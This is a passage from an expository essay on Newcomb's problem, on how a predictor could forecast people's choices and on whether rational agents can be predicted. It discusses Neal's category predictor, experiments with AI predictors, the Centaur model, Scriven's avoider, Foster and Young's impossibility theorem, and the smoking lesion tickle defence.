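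With three or more categories, different policies can produce the same accuracy. In a third example, the categories have shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and one-boxing rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The predictor can reach an accuracy of R = 0.6 by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the first category or for no one in it, as long as he adjusts his forecasts for the other two. Someone who knew only his accuracy couldn't tell whether people in the first category always get the million or never do.

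### Why the overall hit rate is not enough

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took the predictor's high accuracy to mean that a high proportion of all his forecasts are correct. Neal explains that EDT then gives no definite answer, because it needs the accuracy for each choice separately. The table shows why, using a case where 10% of people take one box and the predictor predicts 90% of people correctly overall.

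| Accuracy with one-boxers (R₁) | Accuracy with two-boxers (R₂) | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 94.4% | $500,000 | $56,556 |
| 100% | 88.9% | $1,000,000 | $112,111 |

The predictor in the first row always forecasts two-boxing, so one-boxing loses you $1,000. In general, EDT favours one-boxing when R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1.001. Forecasts unconnected to people's choices always give a sum of exactly 1, however often they are right.

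The reply to Levi is that the problem can specify both accuracies, as it does when R is the same for both choices. Neal finds this the natural reading because it describes the predictor's skill regardless of how many people prefer each option. Wolpert and Benford made a related complaint, that the problem can also be read as making forecast and choice statistically independent. Neal similarly answers that such a predictor would have no skill.

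The stipulation settles how to state the problem, but Levi's point still matters when judging a predictor by his record. In Neal's main example, the predictor with equal accuracies is right about 77% of people. If he forecast two-boxing for everyone, he would be right about 85%, so someone comparing overall hit rates would prefer a predictor who knows nothing about individuals. Judging a predictor therefore requires separate tallies for people who took one box and people who took both, and the rarer choice may supply few cases. If 10 out of 100 past participants took one box, the estimate of R₁ depends on only those ten.

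### Estimating the rates

The predictor can estimate w by sampling people in the way he will later sample participants and counting how many fall into each category. Estimating q is harder. He could describe Newcomb's problem to people and ask what they would do, but their answers may differ from what they would do with real money.

Neal's solution requires a rich and unscrupulous predictor, who tells a large sample of people that they are in a real Newcomb problem with a certain accuracy, say 0.7, and records their choices. He can't yet forecast anything, so he has to fake his record, perhaps by bribing people to say that he predicted their choices correctly. He then puts the observed rates into the two equations to see whether he could reach 0.7. If he couldn't, he draws a new sample and claims a lower accuracy, because people may choose differently when they trust him less. Once he can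 achieve the accuracy he claims, he can stop faking his record and run a real Newcomb problem.

He might never reach that point. People told that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might behave in a way that allows only 0.6, and so on down to chance. Neal considers this unlikely because he sees no reason why people should become less predictable as they lose faith in the predictor, but nobody has run the procedure to find out.

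The predictor also has to limit the number of categories. Twenty yes-or-no traits would define more than a million categories, and he would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to estimate every rate by counting. Neal suggests that the predictor first fit a statistical model in which traits and choices interact only in pairs. With 20 traits, this model has 231 parameters instead of about two million. It will be wrong in places, so the predictor should use it only to sort people into a few new categories, such as those with an estimated one-boxing probability below 10% and those between 10% and 20%. He can then use a fresh sample to estimate the actual rate in each category.

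### Why the method never identifies a rule

This procedure doesn't refer to any decision rule. In Neal's main example, 55% of category 2 one-box. Perhaps that 55% follow EDT and the others follow CDT. Perhaps they all follow CDT, but 55% would feel greedy taking the extra $1,000. Or each of them might choose by an unpredictable whim that favours one box 55% of the time. The values of w, q, p and both accuracies would be the same in all three cases, and so would the predictor's expected record.

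Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to come from anticipating, "explicitly or implicitly", which decision method each person will use. A category predictor might do this implicitly, if the traits he sorts people by happen to be more common among followers of one rule. He can't check whether they are, but he doesn't need to.

The difference would show if people changed their rule while their traits stayed the same. Suppose a popular book on decision theory converts most of the one-boxers in category 2, cutting the category's one-boxing rate from 55% to 5%. The predictor, who hasn't heard of the book, still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the category. His accuracy drops from 77% for both choices to 31% for one-boxers and 69% for two-boxers. These figures add up to 100%, so his forecasts have become useless to a follower of EDT. To regain his accuracy, he has to collect new samples.

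The categories also limit the predictor's accuracy, since he can't distinguish between people in the same one. Neal argues that nearly perfect forecasts would require simulating each person's thoughts. The method also depends on what participants know, because someone who knew their own category and the predictor's policy could work out, before choosing, the probability that the million is there.

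### How people choose when they believe in a predictor

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that they faced a predictor of roughly this kind. After the participants had answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, the experimenters claimed that a program developed at MIT had analysed the answers and forecast each participant's final choice. The categories here would be the possible patterns of earlier answers. According to Neal, box A contained 20 points, and box B contained 250 if the program expected the participant to take B alone. Shafir and Tversky reported separate results for the two choices, as Levi's argument requires. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only box B.

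The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later looked for a rule that could have made its predictions. They found a simple one, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy. The rule matched about 18 of the 26 one-boxers and 10 of the 14 two-boxers. Coin flips would do at least that well only about once in 300 attempts, but 36 earlier questions can be paired in 630 ways, and a researcher could build several rules from each pair. Someone who searched through enough of them would be likely to find one that fits by luck. To measure the rule's real accuracy, Shafir and Tversky would have had to test it on new participants. Neal still finds it plausible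 that a rule of this kind could do significantly better than chance.

The experiment also suggests a reason for one-boxing that comes from neither EDT nor CDT. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, some people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, but would have refused if they had known, whichever choice the other player had made. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some one-boxers would likewise take both boxes if they knew what was in box B, whatever it was, but that uncertainty keeps them from reasoning through the two cases. A predictor could forecast these people's choices from their earlier answers without a theory of why they choose that way. The experiment is weak evidence about serious decisions, however, because the points were worth about a dollar and the session took about 40 minutes.

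*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. Participants were not told how accurate the predictor was. Box A always held $1, and box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only box B, compared with 26 of 100 in a control group where a random wheel decided what went into box B.

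In the second study, which had 601 participants, 15.3% one-boxed with a random generator and 45% with an AI predictor. The rate was 42% when participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that ended by implying it knew what they would do. Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and estimated that an AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing (the number who one-box divided by the number who don't) by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. But the odds ratio was about 2 in the first study and between 4 and 4.5 in the second.

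In the first study, the AI always "predicted" one-boxing. None of the studies used a system that really forecast choices, so the results measure people's trust in a predictor rather than its skill. Naito and Shirado calculated that one-boxing cost participants between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they would have earned by always taking both boxes. The first figure assumes that the AI always forecasts one-boxing, and the second that it always forecasts two-boxing. Taking both boxes earns $1 more every time when the forecast is fixed, but the one-boxers might have earned more if the predictor had been skilled.

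One-boxing doesn't seem to require trust in AI specifically. In the third study, 303 participants read three stories, including one about a company that makes offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere. They chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor.

Naito and Shirado think belief in a predictor shifts people towards evidential reasoning. In the second study, a model based on such reasoning fitted the data somewhat better than a causal one, and a mixture of the two fitted slightly better still. But with these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the AI's accuracy is above two thirds, and participants on average put it at about 62%. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $1.86 and two-boxing at $2.14. Some participants were more confident than average, but the one-boxers'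 beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly from the two-boxers'. Other participants gave reasons that match neither rule. One guessed that the AI would expect caution and so "did the opposite" by taking only box B, which pays nothing if the guess is right.

In the control groups, which used a random generator, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, yet 15.3% of people took only one. The observer who became 95% sure of EDT after seeing a single choice had assumed an error rate of 5%. If the error rate is about 15%, as in the control groups, he should be only 85% sure.

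In the fourth study, 201 participants chose five times and learned the AI's forecast after each round. The AI always forecast one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. Among participants forecast to two-box, one-boxing declined over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the rate in the earlier random-generator groups. Before that last round, anyone in this group who had taken one box every time had seen four wrong forecasts and earned nothing. Across both groups, participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

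So participants kept believing in the predictor despite its failures, though this is not quite as striking as it may seem. The AI's forecasts matched 50.7% of choices in the first round and 59.2% in the last, so an average estimate of 57.6% was not far off. The match improved only because participants changed their behaviour. By the last round, the AI that always forecast two-boxing was right about roughly 69% of its participants but still wrong about every one-boxer, like the predictor in the first row of the table above.

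These studies also suggest which categories a real predictor could use. Among participants facing an AI predictor, Naito and Shirado found no association between one-boxing and sociodemographic traits or beliefs about free will, but people who took more risks or knew more about AI one-boxed more often. The analysis was exploratory and covered a few hundred people, so it could have missed small differences, but a predictor that knew only people's age and sex would probably do badly.

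### Predicting choices across many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a model that forecasts people's real choices. They built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychological experiments, which cover 60,092 people and more than 10 million choices. They wrote the records in plain English, including the instructions, what each participant saw and which keys the participant pressed. Training adjusted the model only to improve its predictions of the participants' responses.

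Centaur gives a probability for each possible response, based on the text so far, including the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the response a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These averages are geometric means, calculated from the reported scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

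It also did better than the alternatives when Binz and colleagues changed the task. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, when the training data included games with two machines or more than three but never exactly three. A third used logical reasoning problems, a subject deliberately left out of the training data. On that test it beat plain Llama, but there was no specialised model to compare it with.

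Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well, but dispute what this shows about cognition. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), argue that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation, and that nothing in Centaur corresponds to basic limits on human thought, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in ways no person would. According to the University of Bristol, where Bowers works, his team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

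In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested what information Centaur relies on. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. It did so even when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When they deleted everything except the participants' responses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the full text, so it does use the context, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

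This is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a predictor who only wants to be right can apparently do well without knowing what the choices are about. Such patterns help only when there is a run of similar choices to continue, however. A person who faces Newcomb's boxes once has no earlier choices between them, and a habit of alternating between two keys would not help predict which option that person will take.

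Predicting a person's next response is also easier than producing a whole series of human-like ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur was better at predicting people's responses than at simulating them. One test was a card-sorting task outside its training data, in which people have to notice that the sorting rule has changed. A specialised model predicted people's responses better than Centaur did, and when Centaur did the task itself, it stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do. The study also found a gap between prediction and simulation in a slot-machine task from the training data, although Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's scores on that task were close to people's.

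Researchers can use a predictor that nobody understands to find an understandable description of how people choose. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A rule generated by another language model said that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A formula that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, although this shows only that people choose as if they weighed the ratings in that way. *Small Foundation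 Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later system, GeCCo, that uses a language model to write such formulas as short programs, which matched or outperformed Centaur.

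## Whether a rational agent must be predictable

Centaur and Neal's category predictor forecast what people do, whether or not it is sensible. A predictor who knew that you were rational might need no samples or past records, because he could work out what you ought to do and forecast that. He could reason like this:

1. Given your beliefs and desires, exactly one act is rational.
2. You are rational, so you will do that act.
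3. The predictor knows your beliefs and desires, and knows that you are rational.
4. He can therefore deduce what you will do.

### If everyone were rational

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had a similar thought when he first came across Newcomb's problem. In a chapter of Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem* that Neal quotes, he recalls thinking that two-boxing was obviously right, that "surely almost everyone will make this choice", and that a predictor could therefore be right about 90% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everyone. He adds that he was wrong about what people choose. Even if he had been right, EDT would still have recommended two-boxing, as it does whenever the forecast is the same for everyone.

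Neal remarks that perfectly rational participants would be trivial to forecast. But if they all made the same choice, there would be no cases from which to measure the predictor's accuracy for the other choice. Neal therefore requires that some participants choose each way, which means that they cannot all be perfectly rational.

Stalnaker had defended the premise of a single rational act in a 1972 letter, printed as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He wrote that there was "only one rational choice", to take both boxes, and that having made it you should bet that you will not find the million. Someone who took one box should bet that they will find it. This advice makes sense only if the forecasts track people's choices even when those choices are irrational, which they would not do if the predictor forecast the rational act for everyone.

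### Disputes and ties

Knowing that you are rational helps the predictor less than it seems to, because philosophers disagree about which act is rational. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. If the predictor knew only that you were a philosopher who had chosen one of these options, he would be right about 56% of the time by predicting two-boxing.

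The predictor does better if he knows which rule an agent follows, but he doesn't need to know whether that rule is correct. To predict Ben, who follows CDT, he only needs to know that Ben wants money. To predict Anna, who follows EDT, he also needs to know how accurate she thinks he is. So the argument works better if "rational" means "follows a certain decision rule without mistakes". An agent who followed a bad rule without mistakes would be just as easy to predict.

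Even a known decision rule may permit more than one act. If Anna puts the predictor's accuracy at exactly 0.5005, both options are worth $500,500 to her and EDT permits either. Neal expects an indifferent person to pick one, swayed by some unconscious bias. The predictor might know about the bias, but he couldn't have deduced it from her rationality. Exact ties are rare when someone chooses alone, since a difference of one cent breaks them, but they are much harder to avoid in competitive games.

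### Choosing at random

You could also toss a coin, but under Nozick's rule against randomising you would win at most $1,000 if the predictor foresaw the toss, even if he could not foresee how the coin would land. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

Suppose the rules allow randomising. In Neal's example, half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee anyone's result, so he forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone in the 0.2 group. Out of 100 participants, about 50 will one-box, about 40 of them from the 0.8 group, so he is right about 80% of one-boxers. By the same reasoning, he is right about 80% of two-boxers. Learning more about the participants cannot improve his accuracy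 unless it lets him foresee the random results.

The predictor's accuracy looks different to a participant. If you have decided to one-box with probability 0.8, you can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. He will certainly be right if you take one box and certainly wrong if you take both. Your overall probability that he is right is still 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, but the standard problem requires the probability to be 0.8 given each choice, and that no longer holds. Neal suggests a weaker requirement for such cases, that nothing you know should change the overall probability.

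Wolpert and Benford (2010) prove in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that this kind of conflict is general. Suppose the forecast has the same probability, greater than one half, of matching your choice whether you one-box or two-box. Then your choice cannot be independent of the forecast unless you one-box with probability 0 or 1. Independence would make a forecast of one-boxing equally likely whichever choice you made, but the predictor's accuracy makes that forecast more likely when you one-box.

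Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem mixes up two incompatible games. In one, you set the probability of your choice and the predictor sets how his forecast depends on your choice, so you should one-box. In the other, your choice is independent of the forecast, so you should two-box. They add that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant to this conflict. Neal's example suggests a less drastic explanation, in which the predictor is 80% accurate for each choice across the population, but each participant's choice is independent of the forecast once the participant's group is given.

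The predictor might instead forecast your probability of one-boxing. In a variant that Neal attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a predictor who expects you to one-box with probability p puts the million in the box with probability p. The best choice is still p = 1 under EDT and p = 0 under CDT. But even if the predictor knows p exactly, the contents of the box match your choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8 and only 50% when p is 0.5.

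Some methods look random only to the person using them. Neal imagines a participant who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know what she will choose until she adds them up, but a predictor who had her number and foresaw the method would know beforehand.

### An agent who defies the forecast

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some rational choices are unpredictable even when the chooser does not randomise. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves. For example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record. The agent never announces a forecast, but the driver infers from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and so takes more care and avoids one.

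Scriven then imagined someone who wants above all to falsify the predictor's forecast. Three conditions apply:

- She chooses rationally between two or more options, and she is able to take any of them.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. If the options are worth between 10 and 60 to her when he foresees them, the bonus for surprise must be more than 50.
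- She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implied that the agent would choose option A. She could draw the same conclusion from the same information, so she would know that he was forecasting A. She would then choose something else, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false forecast or none at all. Adding the fact that she is defiant does not help, because she knows that he knows it.

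Scriven thought this argument stronger than the familiar point that publishing a forecast can make it false. A predictor can normally avoid that problem by keeping his forecast secret, but here he has no correct forecast to keep secret. If the agent randomised over n options, the predictor would still have a 1/n chance of guessing right. Scriven did not deny that the agent's choice has causes, and he thought we could explain it afterwards.

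One objection is that if the predictor knew everything about her, she would have to do what he forecast. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. The guesser knows little, but each guess has an even chance of being the one an all-knowing predictor would have made. After ten rounds, the probability that none of the guesses matched that predictor's is 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows that he can defy an announced forecast, but not that he can always work out a hidden one, which he assumes in the third condition.

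### Whether both can finish computing

Lewis and Richardson attacked this assumption in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They called the two people the predictor and the avoider. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he has enough time and computing power to finish his forecast. The avoider can be sure of defying him only if she has enough of both to finish repeating his calculation. Scriven's argument requires both conditions to hold at once, a requirement Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise.

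They saw no reason to accept that both the predictor and the avoider can finish their calculations, because the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each must do 10% more steps than the other to work out what the other will do. If the avoider does 1,000 steps, a predictor who does 1,100 can finish. The avoider would then need 1,210 steps, after which the predictor would need 1,331, and so on, so no pair of numbers lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, his forecast is right, but if he doesn't finish, he has to guess.

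The premise is easy to miss because two similar claims are true. For any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation to forecast her, and for any given predictor, some avoider could do enough to escape him. Neither claim implies that some avoider could escape every predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to prove. Wolpert and Benford cite a theorem with the same limitation. Any prediction algorithm fails on at least one task, but the task may be different for each algorithm. They say that this result does not resolve Newcomb's paradox.

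The predictor can't succeed by reversing his forecast, because the avoider responds to his final one. Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on her calculation, who postpones her choice until she has finished. No predictor with a finite limit could forecast her choice. But if an avoider could be unlimited, so could a predictor, and neither would stop before finishing. If one of them finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate for ever, which Lewis and Richardson did not accept as possible even in principle.

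I find no gap in this reply, though some of Scriven's position still stands. Two people of similar ability who study each other may each be unable to count on finishing first. The reply also doesn't help a predictor who has to show the avoider his forecast.

### Hidden and announced forecasts

Amanda Askell's essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a prediction that the agent sees. In its example, a machine predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is below 50%, he does it. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after he sees its answer.

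Askell sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- The two can run together, with the prediction fed to the rebel.

People who meet puzzles like this usually give up one of the first two claims. The halting problem, for instance, shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It is hard to believe that Bob couldn't rebel, so Askell is inclined to give up universal prediction. She argues that if agents are free to choose, a predictor cannot always forecast their choices, even when it has full information about them and they do not randomise. She also thinks this may not matter much, because it concerns cases where the prediction influences the choice it predicts.

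An announced forecast can still be right if people's response changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose Carol's probability of going to a party is 1 minus whatever probability you announce. If you announce 50%, you are right. Bob's response jumps at 50%, so no announcement is right for him. The economist Herbert Simon showed that pollsters can sometimes publish an exact forecast of a vote after allowing for its effect on voters. Scriven objected that this can fail when many voters switch sides as soon as a forecast passes 50%, which is the same kind of jump as Bob's.

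Newcomb's predictor hides his forecast, and the agent doesn't earn money just by proving him wrong. If his forecast is wrong, she gets $1,001,000 for taking both boxes but nothing for taking only the opaque one. An agent who wants only money therefore doesn't meet Scriven's second condition, and she has no general reason to defy the forecast.

### Rational players who forecast each other

In some games, players become hard to predict merely by pursuing their own interests. In matching pennies, A and B each turn a coin to Heads or Tails. A wins a dollar if the coins match, and B wins a dollar if they don't. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, both play Heads with probability one half. Each player can then correctly forecast the probability of the other's next move, but not the move itself.

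Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), change the prizes:

| | B plays Heads | B plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays Tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

The players meet every day and their tastes stay the same, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose for now that they care only about the current day. B has alternated between Tails and Heads for ten days, and Tails is next in the pattern. If A expects Tails, she will play Tails to match him. But if B is a good forecaster, he will expect this and play Heads, so A's forecast will be wrong.

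The same thing happens whenever either player is set on one move. A good forecaster would expect that move and choose a definite reply, and no pair of definite moves is a best reply for both. So if both forecast well, both must be randomising. A rational player randomises only when two moves are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will play Heads with probability 0.127, he will randomise only if this equation holds for his own tastes:

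0.127 × value of buying a cone + 0.873 × value of eating chips = 0.127 × value of drinking a coke + 0.873 × value of buying a shake

B's forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. Only finitely many sequences of moves could have occurred by a given day, so only finitely many forecasts are possible. If his tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, they have zero probability of satisfying the equation for any of these forecasts. At least one player is therefore forecasting badly on every day.

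This argument, which builds on earlier work by the economist James Jordan, assumes short-sighted players. Foster and Young's theorem removes that assumption. It covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each move a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff shifts once by an independent random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2. The players know the distribution of these shifts but see only their own payoffs. They then repeat the game forever and observe every move.

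At every point, each player maximises her expected payoff from then on, given her forecasts. She may give the future any weight, as long as she values it less than the present. She may start with any beliefs and learn from the observed moves in any way. She "learns to predict" if the average squared difference between her forecast probabilities and the actual probabilities of her opponent's moves shrinks to zero over time, so she can still make occasional bad forecasts.

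The theorem is that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to settle close to equilibrium.

To prove it, Foster and Young suppose that both players learn to predict. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, before the shifts. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least −λ/2 by tossing a fair coin every day, and the two payoffs on any day add up to at most λ. So if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one player were almost certain to play Heads tomorrow, the other would foresee it, win nearly 1, and toss coins from then on. When λ is small, this would raise the other player's expected payoff too far above zero, so both must randomise tomorrow and on many later days.

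A player who randomises for many days must be indifferent between plans such as playing Heads throughout and playing Tails throughout. Foster and Young show that, over a long enough stretch, increasing one component of her payoffs steadily shifts the advantage towards one of these plans. At most one value of that component therefore makes the plans equally good, and the probability of drawing exactly that value is zero.

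The forecasts are bad in "almost every time period" according to the manuscript, but only "a positive fraction of the time" according to the published abstract (2001). A corollary extends the result to any finite game with normally distributed shifts in the payoffs, but failure in those games has only a positive probability. In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2007) describes the result as an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

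The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. If both players tossed fair coins every day, each would lose at most λ/2 a day compared with the best reply, and each could forecast the other's probabilities exactly. Perfectly rational players become unpredictable because they always choose the better move, however small its advantage. So in these games, slightly less rational players could be more predictable.

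### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more encouraging theorem in 1993. In their model, each player starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies and updates them by Bayes's rule. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history. The theorem assumes that each player initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth". Then, with probability one, both learn to predict each other's play. If they also choose best replies to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

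The two theorems are compatible. A grain of truth would guarantee learning, so Foster and Young's result implies that in their games at least one player lacks it for almost all payoffs. In their example, each player thinks the other plays Heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and starts with an open mind about its value. Each estimates the probability from past moves and chooses the better reply, which is Heads for certain on some days and Tails for certain on others. Neither plays Heads with a fixed probability, so each has ruled out from the start what the other actually does.

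Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty is widespread. He asked whether players who can learn to predict any strategy in some broad set, such as all those that a finite computer program could carry out, could also each have a best reply in that set. He required the set to be "neutral", which means, for example, that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players alike, and includes simple variants of any strategy it contains, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped. In many repeated games, including matching pennies, no beliefs allow the players both to learn to predict every strategy in such a set and to have best replies within it.

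Nachbar's 1996 working paper explains why. For any strategy of A's that doesn't randomise, B has a strategy that beats it every day. If A could learn to predict that strategy, she would not keep losing to it, since she could average zero by tossing coins. So if A's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs, she must be convinced that B won't use the strategy that beats it. But a neutral set that contains A's strategy also contains a strategy of B's that beats it. Allowing randomised strategies doesn't help, because every non-random strategy that a randomising player might end up following must itself be a best reply.

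Nachbar claimed only that caution and rationality don't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction usually fails. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the impossibility result to a more general class of beliefs.

A large set of strategies can satisfy the grain of truth condition if the players share a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of programs, including those that consult the oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as best replies to beliefs about the set. The oracle selects one consistent set of answers, much as a prediction of 50% is consistent with what Carol will do.

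In a known repeated game, players who hold suitable beliefs over this set and choose best replies come close to equilibrium. If the game itself is unknown, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for players who use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it. Unlike Foster and Young's players, they don't always choose the act with the highest expected payoff. A computer can approximate all these strategies ever more closely, but it can't in general determine how close it has come. Mutual prediction is therefore possible in principle, but players must share the oracle's answers before they start to learn from each other.

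### What Newcomb's predictor can still forecast

Newcomb's predictor has a much easier task than a player in these games. He doesn't have to choose a best reply that the agent can observe and exploit, and he knows that the agent wants money. He can deduce her choice if he also knows her rule and relevant beliefs, the rule favours one option, he can finish the calculation, and she follows the rule without mistakes. She may be free to choose otherwise, but she has no reason to.

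If the agent randomises, the predictor can forecast only the probability of each choice. If she one-boxes with probability p, his best possible accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. An outside observer can sometimes forecast how often people will make each choice even when the people involved can't forecast each other. Foster and Young mention players of matching pennies who treat the opponent's past frequencies as a forecast and choose the best reply. Over time, the frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium frequencies, although neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

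## How self-knowledge can break the link between choice and prediction

A predictor forecasts your choice from facts about you, some of which you may be able to discover yourself. If you know them before you choose, your choice may give you no new evidence about what is in the closed box, and EDT then has no reason to recommend taking that box alone. Some defenders of EDT have argued on these grounds that EDT and CDT never disagree about what a sufficiently self-aware agent should do.

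### The smoking lesion

In an example Neal takes from Ahmed, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smokers get lung cancer much more often than other people, but only because a lesion tends to cause both the smoking and the cancer. Smoking itself does no harm in the example. (Real smoking does cause cancer, although the statistician R. A. Fisher argued in the 1950s that a common cause might explain the correlation.) Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion, so CDT tells her to smoke. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain.

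EDT seems to give the opposite advice. Suppose that half of all people have a desire to smoke. The lesion is present in 80% of the people who have the desire and 10% of those who don't. People with the desire smoke with probability 0.9, and people without it smoke with probability 0.1. Among people who are alike in their desire, the lesion makes no further difference to who smokes. A group of 1,000 people would then divide as follows:

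| | Have the lesion | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to smoke, and do | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Want to smoke, but abstain | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not want to smoke, but do | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Do not want to smoke, and abstain | 45 | 405 | 450 |

Of the 500 smokers, 365 have the lesion, which is 73%. Of the 500 people who abstain, 85 have it, or 17%. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1 and cancer −100, and suppose that the lesion always leads to cancer and nothing else does. If Susan uses these percentages, EDT gives her the following values:

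Smoking: 1 − 0.73 × 100 = −72

Abstaining: −0.17 × 100 = −17

EDT would have her give up a pleasure in order to receive better news about a risk that she can't change.

But Susan presumably knows whether she wants to smoke. If she does, only the first two rows of the table apply to her. Of the 450 people who want to smoke and do, 360 have the lesion, and of the 50 who want to smoke but abstain, 40 have it. Both shares are 80%, so the values change:

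Smoking: 1 − 0.8 × 100 = −79

Abstaining: −0.8 × 100 = −80

She should now smoke according to EDT, as well as CDT. Noticing her desire already raised her probability of having the lesion from 45% to 80%, and lighting a cigarette doesn't raise it further. Philosophers call the desire a "tickle" and this argument the tickle defence.

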